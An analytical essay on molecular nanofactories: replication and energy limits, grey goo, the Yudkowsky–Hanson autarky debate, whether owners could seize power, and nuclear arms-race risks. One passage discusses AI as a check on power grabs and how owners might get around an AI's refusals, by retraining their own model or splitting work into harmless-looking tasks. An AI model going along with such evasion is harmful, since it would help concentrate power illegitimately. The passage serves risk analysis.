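People operate most of these microscopes by hand, which would be impractical for thousands of probes. In September 2026, Oak Ridge National Laboratory announced that its scientists had automated much of this work with a machine-learning system. According to the announcement, carried by AZoNano, the system arranged 37 carbon monoxide molecules on copper in a pattern that made the copper's electrons behave as they do in graphene, a single layer of graphite.

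*Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drags molecules into place with a microscope tip at 9.7 K. One program finds the molecules in a microscope image, and another assigns each molecule to a target. A third chooses the voltage, current and tip speed for each move. This third program learned from a reward that increased as the molecule approached its target and jumped to 100 when it arrived. The researchers first trained it on recorded moves, many of them with random settings, and then let it adjust its choices during construction.

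The 37-molecule pattern took about 900 moves over 25 hours. Each molecule took about 24 moves and 40 minutes, four times as long as the ten minutes assumed above for two carbon atoms. The laboratory describes the system as working for more than 25 hours "without a human operator", but also calls the process semi-automated in the same announcement. Narasimha and colleagues report that molecules sometimes moved in the wrong direction, probably because the tip had changed shape. A person then had to repair the tip and restart the program. The researchers also arranged one section by hand to calibrate the instrument, and adjusted the software when moves became less effective.

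The task was also easier than mechanosynthesis. Carbon monoxide slides across copper without forming a new molecule, and in a smaller test structure the researchers accepted a placement error of 0.3 nanometres, about twice the length of a carbon–carbon bond. The system shows software can take over much of an operator's work, which would make large arrays of probes more practical. But it doesn't make an individual probe faster or help it build another probe.

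### Eighty doublings

If a system starts with mass M₀ and doubles every T, its mass after time t is

M = M₀ × 2^(t/T)

A system that starts with mass M₀ needs log₂(M/M₀) doublings to reach mass M. Growing from 10^−15 kg, roughly the mass of a bacterium, to one kilogram takes about 50 doublings. Growing from one kilogram to a million tonnes takes about 30 more.

| Doubling time | From 10^−15 kg to 1 kg | From 1 kg to a million tonnes |
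|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 14 hours | 8 hours |
| 10,000 seconds | 6 days | 3.5 days |
| 1 day | 50 days | 30 days |
| 1 month | 4 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 year | 50 years | 30 years |

The starting size matters little. Starting with a thousand times more material saves only ten doublings, so with a one-day doubling time, reaching a million tonnes would take 70 days instead of 80. Halving the doubling time would save 40 days. In *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), published by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, Phoenix made the same point with a factory that copies itself in a day, which could yield a billion factories in a month.

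The most important number in this calculation is how long a factory would take to make its own mass, and published accounts of *Nanosystems* give different figures for it. Freitas takes a figure of about 1,000 seconds from the book, while Freitas and Merkle later give about an hour and Open Philanthropy gives under 10,000 seconds. All three are fast enough to produce a million tonnes in less than ten days if nothing slows the growth.

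The formula also assumes that new capacity starts producing promptly. Growth is fastest if each part starts producing as soon as it is finished. In that case, a system that makes its own mass in 1,000 seconds doubles in about 690 seconds. Freitas thought that in most designs a copy would start producing only once it was complete, which is simpler but slower. If the copy then sits idle for a week until someone connects it to power and feedstock, the doubling time is at least a week, however fast the factory is.

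### What would slow the growth

Breakdowns reduce the growth rate directly. If a device takes time C to make its own mass and works for an average time L before it fails, then

growth rate = 1/C − 1/L

If C is three days and devices never fail, capacity doubles about every two days. If devices last an average of four days, it doubles about every eight days, and if they last an average of less than three, the factory shrinks. Impure feedstock would shorten L, because stray molecules clog the intakes and react with the tools. The first working system would probably need unusually pure feedstock and break down often, so its builders might have to redesign it several times before it grew quickly. Errors are also more likely to spoil a copy of a larger design, as Freitas and Merkle point out about their own assembler.

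A factory that depends on even one outside part can stop growing exponentially. Suppose 1% of its mass is a component it can't make, and suppliers can deliver ten tonnes of this component a day. The factory can then add at most 1,000 tonnes a day. If it would otherwise double daily, it grows exponentially to roughly 1,000 tonnes and linearly after that. Growing from one kilogram to a million tonnes takes almost three years, compared with 30 days if the factory could make everything itself.

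The RepRap project, started in 2005, developed a 3D printer that can print its own plastic parts, but people still have to buy its motors and electronics. Chip factories can't make chip factories either. Freitas and Merkle quote the resulting design rule that an assembler must consist of materials it can handle. This rule is hard to meet because a factory made mostly of diamond also needs conductors, insulators and computers. Phoenix told GiveWell that finding materials strong and conductive enough could particularly delay exponential manufacturing.

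Energy becomes a problem later, when the factory is already large. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, making a million tonnes in a day takes about 116 gigawatts, the output of more than a hundred large nuclear reactors. The true figure might be higher or lower:

| Energy per kilogram | Power to make a million tonnes in a day | Share of human energy use in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MJ | 1.2 GW | 0.01% |
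| 10 MJ | 116 GW | 1% |
| 100 MJ | 1,160 GW | 10% |

The comparison uses Freitas's estimate that humanity consumed about 12,000 gigawatts in 1998. The first and last rows are Drexler's figures, as Freitas reports them. The 100 MJ figure is for ordinary designs with no special energy-saving measures. The 0.1 MJ figure is for a factory in which nearly every step is reversible, so the machinery recovers most of the energy it puts in. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve the lower figure.

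The energy needed also depends on the raw material. Turning acetylene into diamond and hydrogen releases about 9 MJ per kilogram of diamond, so a factory fed with acetylene might draw much less than 10 MJ of electricity per kilogram, although someone would already have spent that energy making the acetylene. Carbon dioxide from the air is free, but turning it into diamond takes at least about 33 MJ per kilogram, however good the machinery is.

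If a factory's doubling time stays constant, the power it needs doubles along with its mass. A factory that uses 100 MJ to build each kilogram and copies itself in 1,000 seconds would need 100 kilowatts when it weighed one kilogram, which a small workshop could supply. After about 27 doublings, or seven and a half hours, it would weigh roughly 120,000 tonnes and need as much power as the whole world used in 1998. It couldn't keep up that pace unless its owners built power stations just as quickly.

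The factory could build solar panels to power itself, but each panel would take time to generate as much energy as was used to make it. Suppose each square metre of panel weighs one kilogram and delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night. If making a kilogram of panel takes 10 MJ, the panel generates that much energy in about three days. If it takes 100 MJ, the panel needs about a month. A system that powers itself this way could double every few days in the first case and every few weeks in the second. Lighter panels would shorten these times.

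Nearly all of this energy may end up as heat. Removing 116 gigawatts with river water that warms by 10 °C would take about 2,800 cubic metres a second, close to the average flow of the Rhine. The owners could spread the work over many sites or several months. But one secret building couldn't plausibly make a million tonnes in a day at 10 MJ per kilogram.

These limits apply much less to the early stages. Growing from a bacterium's mass to a few kilograms takes little power and feedstock, so a group with a complete, reliable, self-copying system could do it quickly and without attracting much notice. The final doublings, which produce nearly all the mass, strain power supplies and rivers.

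### Grey goo

If self-copying machines could feed on living things, they could multiply outside a factory without pipes or power lines. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that artificial omnivorous "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People soon called this scenario grey goo, though Drexler's point was that the replicators might be uninteresting, not that they would be grey or sticky.

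Freitas made the first detailed estimate of how quickly a replicator could multiply. He began with a single 70-million-atom replicator that copies itself every 100 seconds. If copying time were the only limit, its descendants would use up all the carbon in living things in about two hours.

Replicators carried by wind at ten metres a second from one release site would take about a month to cover the Earth. But an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes, so distance offers little protection against a deliberate attack.

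Heat is the more important limit in Freitas's analysis. The Earth can lose extra heat only by getting warmer and radiating more:

total heat released = 4πR²εσT⁴

Here R is the Earth's radius, T is its surface temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant and ε measures how well the surface radiates. Freitas subtracted the heat arriving as sunlight, and the remainder is the most the replicators can release without pushing the temperature above T. At 100 MJ per kilogram, replicators that kept global warming to about 4 °C would need about 20 months to finish. Faster ones would warm the planet more and be detectable sooner. Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would detect any such outbreak early enough to respond.

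The 20-month figure applies only to replicators that keep the planet relatively cool, so it is less reassuring than it seems. Freitas's table gives about 12 days for the final doubling if the temperature can rise to the boiling point of water. Finney pointed out that someone could scatter the seeds as dust for months before they began to grow. Each seed would then multiply as fast as local heat allowed, so a large part of the growth could happen before the global temperature rose noticeably.

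The calculation also depends heavily on efficiency. At 0.1 MJ per kilogram, the final doubling could take as little as 1,000 seconds without boiling the oceans, although no known design is that efficient. In a May 2000 reply to a message from Finney, Peter McCluskey questioned whether all of the heat would have to slow the replicators. Freitas's paper contains a partial answer. The heat from burning all living things would warm the oceans by only about a hundredth of a degree if it spread evenly through them. But replicators feeding on leaves would release their heat into the leaves and the surrounding still air, which conducts heat poorly.

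A shortage of sulphur would also slow them. Diamond machines of the kinds Drexler designed contain 4–8% sulphur, while living things contain about 0.2%. Freitas calculated that waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, although a designer might be able to use less of it.

Early detection helps only if someone can stop the outbreak. Freitas and Merkle recount that Freitas thought effective countermeasures should be possible but would take a great deal of work. Bill Joy, a computer scientist whose essay on the dangers of new technology had appeared that spring, objected that a global defence system built from the same technology would be too dangerous to deploy.

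### Factories without free-living replicators

In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Phoenix and Drexler argued that fast growth does not require free-living replicators. A nanofactory can get purified feedstock through a pipe and instructions from an outside computer. It can build another factory on command, but it cannot find feedstock on its own, and it stops if someone cuts off the feedstock or the instructions. Drexler accepted that physics allows runaway replicators but said that no one could build them with the tools of the time.

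This is a convincing argument that grey goo wouldn't result from a simple accident in a well-designed factory. A free-living replicator would need abilities that a factory doesn't. Phoenix listed several for GiveWell, including a miniature mobile factory, a system for harvesting materials, equipment to process them and a computer in every machine. He saw no practical use for such a replicator, but thought someone would probably try to make one eventually. The safer factory design doesn't protect against that person. Phoenix was more worried about weapons that don't need to copy themselves, because ordinary nanofactories could produce them in large numbers.

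### Could the replicators beat bacteria?

More recently, some writers have argued that free-living replicators would have no large advantage over bacteria even if someone built them. Copying and arranging information takes a minimum amount of energy, and evolution has had billions of years to bring cells close to that minimum. By this argument, better materials can't make a replicator much more efficient than a cell.

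The chemistry gives this some support. Sugar is 40% carbon by weight, so building a kilogram of diamond takes at least 2.5 kilograms of sugar. At Drexler's figure of 100 MJ per kilogram, supplying the energy would take more than six kilograms of sugar. *E. coli* needs only about two kilograms to make a kilogram of new cells, measured dry. A diamond replicator would therefore need much more sugar than bacteria do to build the same dry mass.

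But organisms also compete in other ways. A replicator that copied itself every 100 seconds could take the food before bacteria could, and no existing predator or virus could digest diamond. Introduced species often spread because they have left their enemies behind, not because they use energy better than native species. Cells are also far from the physical limit at some tasks. Crops typically store only about 1% of the sunlight that reaches them, while commercial solar panels turn more than 20% into electricity. Drexler's 1986 warning included artificial plants with solar-cell leaves, and the argument about efficient copying doesn't rule those out.

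## Would a working factory free its owners from everyone else?

A factory's owners can't dominate people who can stop them by refusing to cooperate, however fast the factory grows. In March 1920 the German politician Wolfgang Kapp and a group of army officers sent troops into Berlin and declared themselves the government. Senior officials ignored their orders, the central bank refused to hand over money, and a general strike cut off gas, water and electricity, so Kapp gave up after four days.

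Rulers need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and firms need workers, suppliers and customers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company wants its model Claude to behave, calls this need for cooperation a "natural check" on people who try to seize power. Some governments funded by oil revenue depend less on taxpayers than others do, but still buy drilling equipment abroad. The owners of a factory that made its own equipment and energy might need even less from other people.

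### Yudkowsky's case for independence

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated on a blog whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. In one, *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky discussed nanotechnology as a simpler case than AI.

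Yudkowsky began with computers. No country has ever turned a lead in computing into control of the world, though one might expect such a lead to keep growing because people use computers to design better computers. He thought this was partly because everyone who works on computers depends on outside suppliers. For example, Douglas Engelbart's team invented the mouse and built very advanced software in the 1960s, but it still had to buy its chips and electricity. Better software didn't let the team improve the chips or make the electricity cheaper, so its improvements could build on each other only in the work it did itself.

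A nanofactory would let its owners do much more of the work themselves:

- *Parts.* All atoms of an element are chemically alike, so the surroundings contain what Yudkowsky called "an unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts".
- *Equipment.* The factory can make more factories.
- *Energy.* It can make solar cells.

This is why Yudkowsky worried more about nanotechnology than about a lead in making cars. A carmaker buys steel, chips and machine tools from other firms, and can't use its cars to build another car factory. But his argument assumes an extremely general factory. If the factory could build only with carbon and hydrogen, it couldn't use most of the atoms around it as parts.

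Yudkowsky also imagined sending machines back in time. If someone in 1950 received a modern computer, even the Soviet government probably couldn't use it to take over the world, because nobody could make more of them. But a nanofactory that came with a library of designs for things like fusion generators and "surveillance bacteria" might let its owner take over. The owner would be limited only by how quickly they could develop and use new products.

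The library is crucial, and the first group to build a nanofactory wouldn't have one. Yudkowsky recognised this problem, writing that self-copying machines don't give their owners weapons or a way to govern, both of which take a great deal of design work. He thought *Nanosystems* made properly conservative assumptions about everything except debugging, where he said Drexler assumed that a broken component always fails visibly, immediately and without side effects. Making software behave still takes an enormous amount of work, even though programmers control every bit in a computer.

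Yudkowsky therefore accepted that nanotechnology might arrive gradually, without giving anyone a sudden advantage. Factories might make 25% of their own parts, then 90%, then 99%, while several countries stayed roughly level with one another. In a later comment, he wrote that one participant could probably dominate nanotechnology if everyone kept their advances secret, but probably not if they shared them. He thought AI was more dangerous because one project might pull ahead even if everyone tried to share.

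Abundant computing could solve the design problem by giving a factory's owners their own designers. Yudkowsky imagined "uploads", working copies of human minds that run on computers. He thought that if nanofactories already existed when the first uploads could do research, the uploads might run 10,000 times faster than a human brain and do more than a year's thinking in an hour. He guessed that a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity would be enough to run more uploads than there are people in a human research group.

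He didn't expect this to happen, and thought it more likely that someone would use the same computers to build a dangerous AI. But the argument works equally well if AI systems do the designing instead of uploads. Without uploads or AI systems to design things, the owners could make almost anything they had a design for, but they would have few designs.

### Hanson's case for trade

Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky* ("autarky" means economic self-sufficiency), argued that people who write about the future expect far too much self-sufficiency. He first posted the argument to a mailing list in September 1999 and reused parts of it in the 2008 debate. He suggested that people make this mistake because human minds evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used. Even if that explanation is true, it doesn't show that a self-sufficient factory is impossible, and Hanson didn't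 claim that it does. His main argument was that self-sufficiency costs too much.

Until a few centuries ago, most people lived in groups that could survive without trade. Modern goods contain parts from distant places, made from materials that come from elsewhere. Transport is expensive, but people who specialise in one task and work near other specialists become so much better at it that the transport is worth paying for. Isolated groups improve over time, but groups that trade improve too and remain far more capable. Hanson pointed out that self-sufficient colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build than colonies in space, yet hardly anyone wants to build them.

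Large plants also have an advantage when they process materials in bulk. In a 2008 post, *Whither Manufacturing?*, Hanson gave a rough rule that a plant's output grows with its volume while its cost grows with its surface area. By this rule, a plant with a thousand times the output costs only a hundred times as much, so each unit costs a tenth as much to make. Small plants have advantages too, such as cheaper delivery and more varied products. Hanson concluded that there was no general law that production becomes more local.

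Hanson also questioned how much a nanofactory would save. At the time, manufacturing made up about 15% of the economy, and manufacturing equipment about 5%. Precise control of atoms would directly make only the equipment cheap. To make the rest of manufacturing cheap, a factory would also need to run without people, handling its own quality control, waste and errors. He thought this would require AI "far more advanced than we presently possess".

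These percentages show that cheap goods wouldn't make everything cheap. But they measure what people spend on today's products at today's prices, so they are a poor guide to how much power a factory would give its owners. A group that wanted a million armed drones, for example, would care about what the drones cost to make, not about manufacturing's share of the economy.

People who want power may also pay extra for independence, so a determined group might not choose trade even though it is usually cheaper. In the 1930s and during the Second World War, Germany made fuel from coal at several times the cost of imported oil, because an enemy could cut off the imports. It still ran short of fuel, especially after Allied bombers attacked the plants in 1944.

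### Does automation make production local?

In reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a nanofactory would be unusually easy to automate and that its owners would have unusually good reasons to do so. Anyone who performs an operation a trillion times has to automate it. A chip would be useless if each transistor needed a person to watch it. A nanofactory would also be a closed system with regular parts and no people walking around inside. He still expected automation to increase gradually, with each operator looking after an ever larger system until some factories needed no operators.

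Hanson agreed that automation would probably increase gradually, but said this needn't make production local. Different groups could each automate one stage of production and ship parts to each other. Yudkowsky disagreed, using computers as an analogy. Special-purpose chips are faster at many tasks, and sending data costs almost nothing, yet an ordinary computer does most of its work on its own general-purpose chips. He admitted this "proves nothing". Hanson replied that both computing and manufacturing were probably well adapted to present conditions, and that nobody knew which way future conditions would push them.

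Computing has since moved closer to Hanson's view. People now send much of their hardest computing to distant data centres full of specialised chips. The most advanced chips come from a handful of plants, which depend on a single Dutch company for their most important machines. Computing is only an analogy, but Yudkowsky used it to support his argument, and it no longer does.

How much isolation would hurt a group depends largely on its rivals. Suppose a factory that could double its capacity in a day if it traded freely takes ten days because it has to make everything itself. Hanson estimates that the world economy takes about fifteen years to double, so the isolated factory would still grow more than 500 times faster, and the slowdown would hardly matter. But if rivals also had nanofactories and traded with each other, they would double their capacity ten times while the isolated group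 doubled its own once. Hanson's argument is therefore much stronger when many groups have nanofactories than while only one group has one.

### Fifty people and a nanofactory

Suppose fifty people own a nanofactory that can copy itself and make diamond parts, computers, robots and solar panels. They have the factory's complete design and a piece of land, and everyone else has stopped trading with them. They would still need several things:

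| Need | Could the factory supply it? | Could AI systems supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Product designs | No | Mostly, if they can do engineering without much help |
| Control software | No | Mostly |
| Testing | It can make prototypes and instruments | Partly, but physical tests still take time |
| Rare elements | It can make mining machines, but not the elements | No, though they might find substitutes |
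| Land | No | No |
| Energy | Yes, if there is land for solar panels | No, though they could improve the panels |
| People to operate the products | It can make robot bodies | Yes, if the systems are capable and obedient |

#### Designs and testing

The owners' worst shortage would probably be of designs. In Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, local factories eventually become so cheap that they usually stand idle, and design becomes one of the main costs of a product, as it already is for software and music. Hanson added that the advantage of owning a self-copying factory would depend partly on having designs that made use of it.

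Fifty people can't produce many designs. If a new aircraft takes 2,000 engineers five years, that is 10,000 person-years of work, which would take fifty people 200 years. They could copy existing designs for simple goods, but most of those are for materials such as steel and plastic. A part that works in steel may crack if it is made of diamond.

AI systems could remove most of this shortage, but tests would still take time. If AI makes a share p of a project s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by

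1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose thinking takes four-fifths of the time in the aircraft project and physical testing takes one-fifth. Even if AI does the thinking 10,000 times faster, the project goes only five times faster and takes about a year. The factory could shorten this by making prototypes overnight and letting the owners run many tests at once. But some faults, such as slow wear, take a long time to appear.

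#### Materials, land and energy

Carbon would be easy to get. A tonne of diamond contains as much carbon as roughly five million cubic metres of air, which a modest wind would carry through a large collector in a few hours. The supply of rarer elements needed would depend on whether the factory reuses its tools. CBN's first carbon-placing tool uses one germanium atom for every two carbon atoms it places. If the factory threw each tool away, a kilogram of diamond would take about three kilograms of germanium. If it reloaded its tools, 10^17 devices with a thousand such tools each would need only about a hundredth of a gram in total. The owners could easily store that much before anyone stopped trading with them. Products that need large amounts of a scarce element would be harder to supply, because no chemical process can turn one element into another.

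The factory's energy supply would depend mainly on land. If solar panels yield 40 watts per square metre and each kilogram of product takes 100 megajoules to make, producing ten tonnes a day requires about 0.3 square kilometres of panels, the area of a farm. A thousand tonnes a day requires 29 square kilometres, and a million tonnes requires 29,000, nearly the area of Belgium. Fifty people could therefore supply themselves generously from private land, but they couldn't replace a large country's industry without using land that other people own and governments control.

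### Who would operate everything?

The factory could make thousands of vehicles and weapons, but fifty people couldn't operate them all by hand. Governing takes even more people. Military planners sometimes use a rule of thumb of 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 inhabitants of a hostile area. By that rule, fifty people could control about 2,500 inhabitants, and controlling a city of a million would take 20,000 soldiers or police.

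In a mailing-list reply to Hanson in September 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that a sudden takeover would probably need at least a small country or a very large laboratory, and more likely a large country. He made an exception for a small laboratory if AI could partly automate design by the time someone built an assembler. Hanson answered "Fair enough". AI systems can already do a good deal of engineering and programming, so Yudkowsky's exception now looks like the normal case. This also weakens Hanson's doubts about automating a factory, but not his point about trade, because other groups would have AI too.

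Anthropic warns that advanced AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, whose refusal to follow orders would then no longer stop anyone. A nanofactory's owners could use such AI to replace their staff, just as the factory would replace their suppliers.

Anthropic's answer is for Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such a project needs, and to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This could work against a group that has to rent its AI from a company, especially if the company can also cut off access. It would protect much less against a group that runs its own copy of a model and can retrain it, and a group with a nanofactory might be able to make the computers for this itself. The owners could also divide a project into tasks that look harmless, such as designing a motor or a battery, though they would find it harder to disguise an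 order to arrest legislators.

The owners could also face disobedience, from their AI systems or from each other. If AI systems run the factory, guard the site and design the weapons, the owners depend on those systems to follow instructions. The owners also depend on each other, and each one gains power over the rest as the group needs fewer outsiders. Any of the fifty could refuse to continue, warn a government or leave with a copy of the design.

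### Being rich and being in charge

A nanofactory could make its owners extremely rich. Hanson compared the owners of the technical standards for home factories to Intel and Microsoft, and expected them to have a "commanding position in the economy". But a company in that position is still subject to the law. The US government sued Microsoft in 1998 and eventually forced it to change how it dealt with computer makers.

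A much richer company might be an even more tempting target. During the 2008 debate, guest contributor Carl Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would fail to nationalise a firm with a large lead in uploads. The same reasoning applies to a nanofactory, which has to stand on some country's territory. Hanson thought whoever gained such a lead would normally seek profits within a system of property and law, as most successful firms do, and warned that talk of total victory could push rivals into fighting for it. Yudkowsky replied that some technologies give the leader the option of taking over whether or not anyone talks about it.

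Yudkowsky's argument about supplies is a good reason to expect that the owners of a very general factory could become rich and survive a boycott, but a much weaker reason to expect that they could govern anyone. With a nanofactory, Kapp could have kept the lights on in his offices during the strike, but the officials could still have ignored him. He would have needed machines to do their jobs or some way to force them to obey, and he would also have had to stop the army from taking the factory.

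## Could its owners defeat or disarm existing states?

Every government has police or soldiers, and nine have nuclear weapons. In "Engines of Destruction", a chapter of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that a state with self-copying assemblers could quickly build huge numbers of advanced weapons, or wage a kind of germ warfare with programmable machines. He expected AI to help design the weapons, plan the strategy and do the fighting.

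Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) worked out the military argument in much more detail and also made most of the best objections to it. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology described a "winner-take-all situation" in which the first country or group to pull ahead would have every reason to take molecular manufacturing away from everyone else. They thought a lead of a few months might be enough. Treder had already written in *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel* (2006) that if only one side had such technology, a war might end quickly and leave the winner "in total command of the world".

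These writers reasoned from what a nanofactory might be able to make. Phoenix and Treder knew of no detailed published study of the weapons, let alone of how a war would go.

### What a nanofactory would add to an army

If the factory works as its designers hope, it could produce weapons in large numbers. Phoenix and Treder cite a preliminary estimate that it would use about 200 kilowatt-hours (720 megajoules) per kilogram of product, seven times Drexler's figure for ordinary designs. Even at that rate, a large nuclear reactor could supply enough electricity to make a million one-kilogram drones in about eight days. But having many weapons doesn't guarantee victory. Ukraine made more than a million drones in 2024, which helped it hold its lines but did not drive the Russian army out.

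The evidence for better materials is good. Altmann, a German physicist, writes in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005) that carbon nanotubes have 100 times the tensile strength of steel at a sixth of the density, though engineers would have to turn them into long fibres to use that strength. Stronger, lighter vehicles could carry more, and smaller computers would let cheap weapons operate by themselves. However, much of this can happen without assemblers. Altmann was writing about ordinary nanotechnology, and in his longer study, *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), he expected it to produce tiny computers and autonomous systems of many sizes within 10 to 20 years. Phoenix and Treder accepted that if molecular manufacturing came as late as 2040 or 2050, other technologies would already have matched many of its strengths. They thought such a long delay implausible, but it now looks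 quite likely.

Short development cycles would also help the owners. A nanofactory could build a prototype within hours of receiving the design, and the prototype would cost no more than any later copy. Phoenix and Treder expected software to be most of the work in developing weapons that respond to their surroundings, and AI can now write much of that software. Testing is harder. Gubrud complained that people who imagine future wars assume their own weapons will work "without a hitch" while the enemy behaves as expected. He argued that the easy American victory over Iraq in 1991 doesn't support this assumption, because Iraq was outnumbered, had no allies and was using weapons a generation old. Anyone who attacks a nuclear power has to succeed at the first attempt and can't rehearse on the real target.

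The owners might also be able to act before anyone noticed. Nuclear weapons programmes are slow, expensive and fairly easy to track, whereas Phoenix and Treder thought someone could smuggle a "starter" nanofactory more easily than a stick of gum. The early stages of growth would also use little power. But the owners would eventually have to move the weapons out of the building, and attacking all of a large country's nuclear forces would mean getting machines into many guarded bases and across the oceans. The more machines they sent, the more likely someone would be to find one.

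Surveillance would matter most against nuclear forces, because many of them survive by hiding.

### What a second strike requires

A country has a secure second strike if it can absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Countries usually achieve this by putting missiles on submarines, moving them on trucks or burying them in hardened silos. Britain keeps at least one nuclear-armed submarine at sea at all times, and each prime minister writes letters telling the commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. Killing Britain's leaders would not be enough to prevent retaliation.

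Suppose a country has N warheads, and an attacker can destroy or intercept each one with probability p. If the outcomes are independent,

chance that no warhead gets through = p^N

For a country with 1,000 warheads:

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | almost zero |
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

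Even one warhead can do enormous damage. *Global Catastrophic Risks* estimates that a one-megaton bomb would kill about 250,000 people in Detroit and well over a million in Manhattan. Most modern warheads are smaller, but an attacker who wanted a 90% chance of escaping all retaliation would still have to miss no more than about one warhead in 10,000.

In reality the outcomes wouldn't be independent. An attacker who found every submarine would do far better than the table shows, and one who missed a single submarine might face dozens of warheads. A flaw in the attacker's software could also make thousands of weapons fail together.

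Unless an attacker disarmed its opponent almost completely, it would need the opponent to choose not to retaliate. A government that had lost most of its missiles but none of its cities might surrender, because retaliation would bring an even worse attack. An attacker could also advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a nuclear war. But either approach would leave the attacker dependent on an opposing leader's judgement in an extreme crisis.

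### Could molecular manufacturing disarm a nuclear power?

Gubrud gave four reasons to think it could:

- *Sabotage.* Machines as small as insects could slip into a country, find its weapons and disable them all at an agreed moment.
- *Detection at sea.* Enough tiny sensors would make it impossible to hide anything as large as a missile submarine.
- *Interception.* A factory could make small, capable interceptors in almost any number.
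- *Shelter.* Machines could dig deep tunnels for the whole population, perhaps within days, so that a limited nuclear attack would kill far fewer people.

He concluded from these that a sufficiently advanced power could probably disarm even the United States of 1997 "with assured impunity". He gave no calculations, and rough figures suggest that the difficulty varies considerably.

If a sensor can detect a submarine from 100 metres away, covering the top 400 metres of the world's oceans would take roughly 90 billion sensors, weighing about a million tonnes at ten grams each. If the range is one kilometre, 190 million sensors weighing 1,900 tonnes would be enough. A mature nanofactory could probably make either quantity, so the main uncertainties are the sensors' range, their power supply and how they would report what they found. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, and sound travels only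 about 1.5 kilometres a second and would reveal the sensors. An attacker could use fewer sensors by following submarines from port, but navies look hardest there for anything following them.

Building the shelters quickly or secretly seems much less plausible. Giving 100 million people ten cubic metres each means removing about 2.7 billion tonnes of rock, close to a third of the weight of coal the world mines in a year. Gubrud recognised that such construction would alarm rivals. They might strike before it was finished.

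Gubrud didn't expect anyone to disarm a nuclear power in practice, because his scenario requires one side to race ahead while the other does nothing. A threatened country could hide its weapons better and build more of them. He estimated that, with conventional technology alone, China or India could reach tens of thousands of warheads in about a decade, and the United States hundreds of thousands. He thought nanomachines would be especially vulnerable to radiation, which a defender could spread deliberately. He also doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal, even if their experts said the attack would work.

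Most of these objections are strong if the lead is visible and lasts for years. They are weaker if a factory grows from a tabletop to a thousand tonnes in a few weeks, because a country can't build thousands of warheads in that time and would have to rely on the forces it already had. Phoenix and Treder's belief that a few months could be decisive therefore depends on very fast growth and on the owners having designed and tested the weapons in advance.

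A large enough lead might overcome nuclear deterrence, but nobody has shown how large it would have to be. The owners would have to develop, in secret, the means to find nuclear weapons, sabotage them and intercept any that were launched. These would have to work with almost no failures against every nuclear power that might retaliate.

### A race between near-equals

Gubrud was more worried about a world in which nobody had a decisive lead. He argued that two countries with similar nanofactories would be in more danger than the United States and the Soviet Union were during the Cold War.

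One is the pressure to start building first. If both sides' forces double every T, a head start of h gives the leader an advantage of

2^(h/T)

Gubrud suggested that replication might take as little as fifteen minutes. At that speed, a country that started an hour late would face odds of 16 to 1. If capacity doubles every day, a week's head start gives an advantage of 128 to 1. The same head start gives an advantage of only 18% if capacity doubles monthly, and about 1% if it doubles yearly. The danger comes mainly from very fast replication, and slower factories would leave much more time for diplomacy.

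The advantage is also temporary, because growth slows once the leader runs short of energy or materials, and the other side can then catch up. This could make an attack more likely, since the leader would have a reason to act before the advantage disappeared.

Gubrud's other reason is that the side that fires first might win. In the oceans and in orbit, where no country can exclude the others, opposing machines would spread out and mingle. The more machines there were, the closer each would be to an enemy, and the less warning it would have of an attack. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, but a laser in orbit could hit a target one kilometre away in a few millionths of a second. Even if both sides would be safe as long as neither attacked, each might fear that the other would strike first. Gubrud compares this with the introduction of long-range missiles around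 1960, which cut warning times to minutes and helped bring about the Cuban missile crisis.

Phoenix and Treder added that the Cold War had only two main powers, while dozens of countries might build nanofactories. Arsenals that could double in days would be hard to count. Robot soldiers and rapid rebuilding would reduce an aggressor's losses, and countries that made everything at home would lose less trade by fighting. The trade argument is the weakest. Robin Hanson gave good reasons to expect trade to continue, and heavy trade between Britain and Germany did not prevent war in 1914.

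They also described a trap in which everyone expects the first country with the technology to strike at once, so a country that develops it without being attacked concludes that it is first and strikes. This reasoning is not very convincing, because a country might escape attack if its rival was unready, deterred or unwilling. The United States did not use its early monopoly on atomic bombs to disarm the Soviet Union. Phoenix and Treder warned that if people wrongly accepted the case for instability, they could provoke the predicted attacks.

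#### Defence and dispersal

A race would be less dangerous if defence were easier than attack. Phoenix told GiveWell in 2014 that he expected attack to be much easier, because defenders would face so many possible weapons. 80,000 Hours suggests that the technology might instead favour defensive weapons. There is little evidence for either view, and the balance between attack and defence could differ between oceans, cities and computer networks.

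Good defences can also make war more likely. A country with deep shelters and many interceptors has less reason to fear retaliation, which makes it more threatening to its rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972 partly for this reason. Phoenix and Treder suggested that an open research organisation could develop defensive technology and give it to everyone, which would at least avoid favouring one side.

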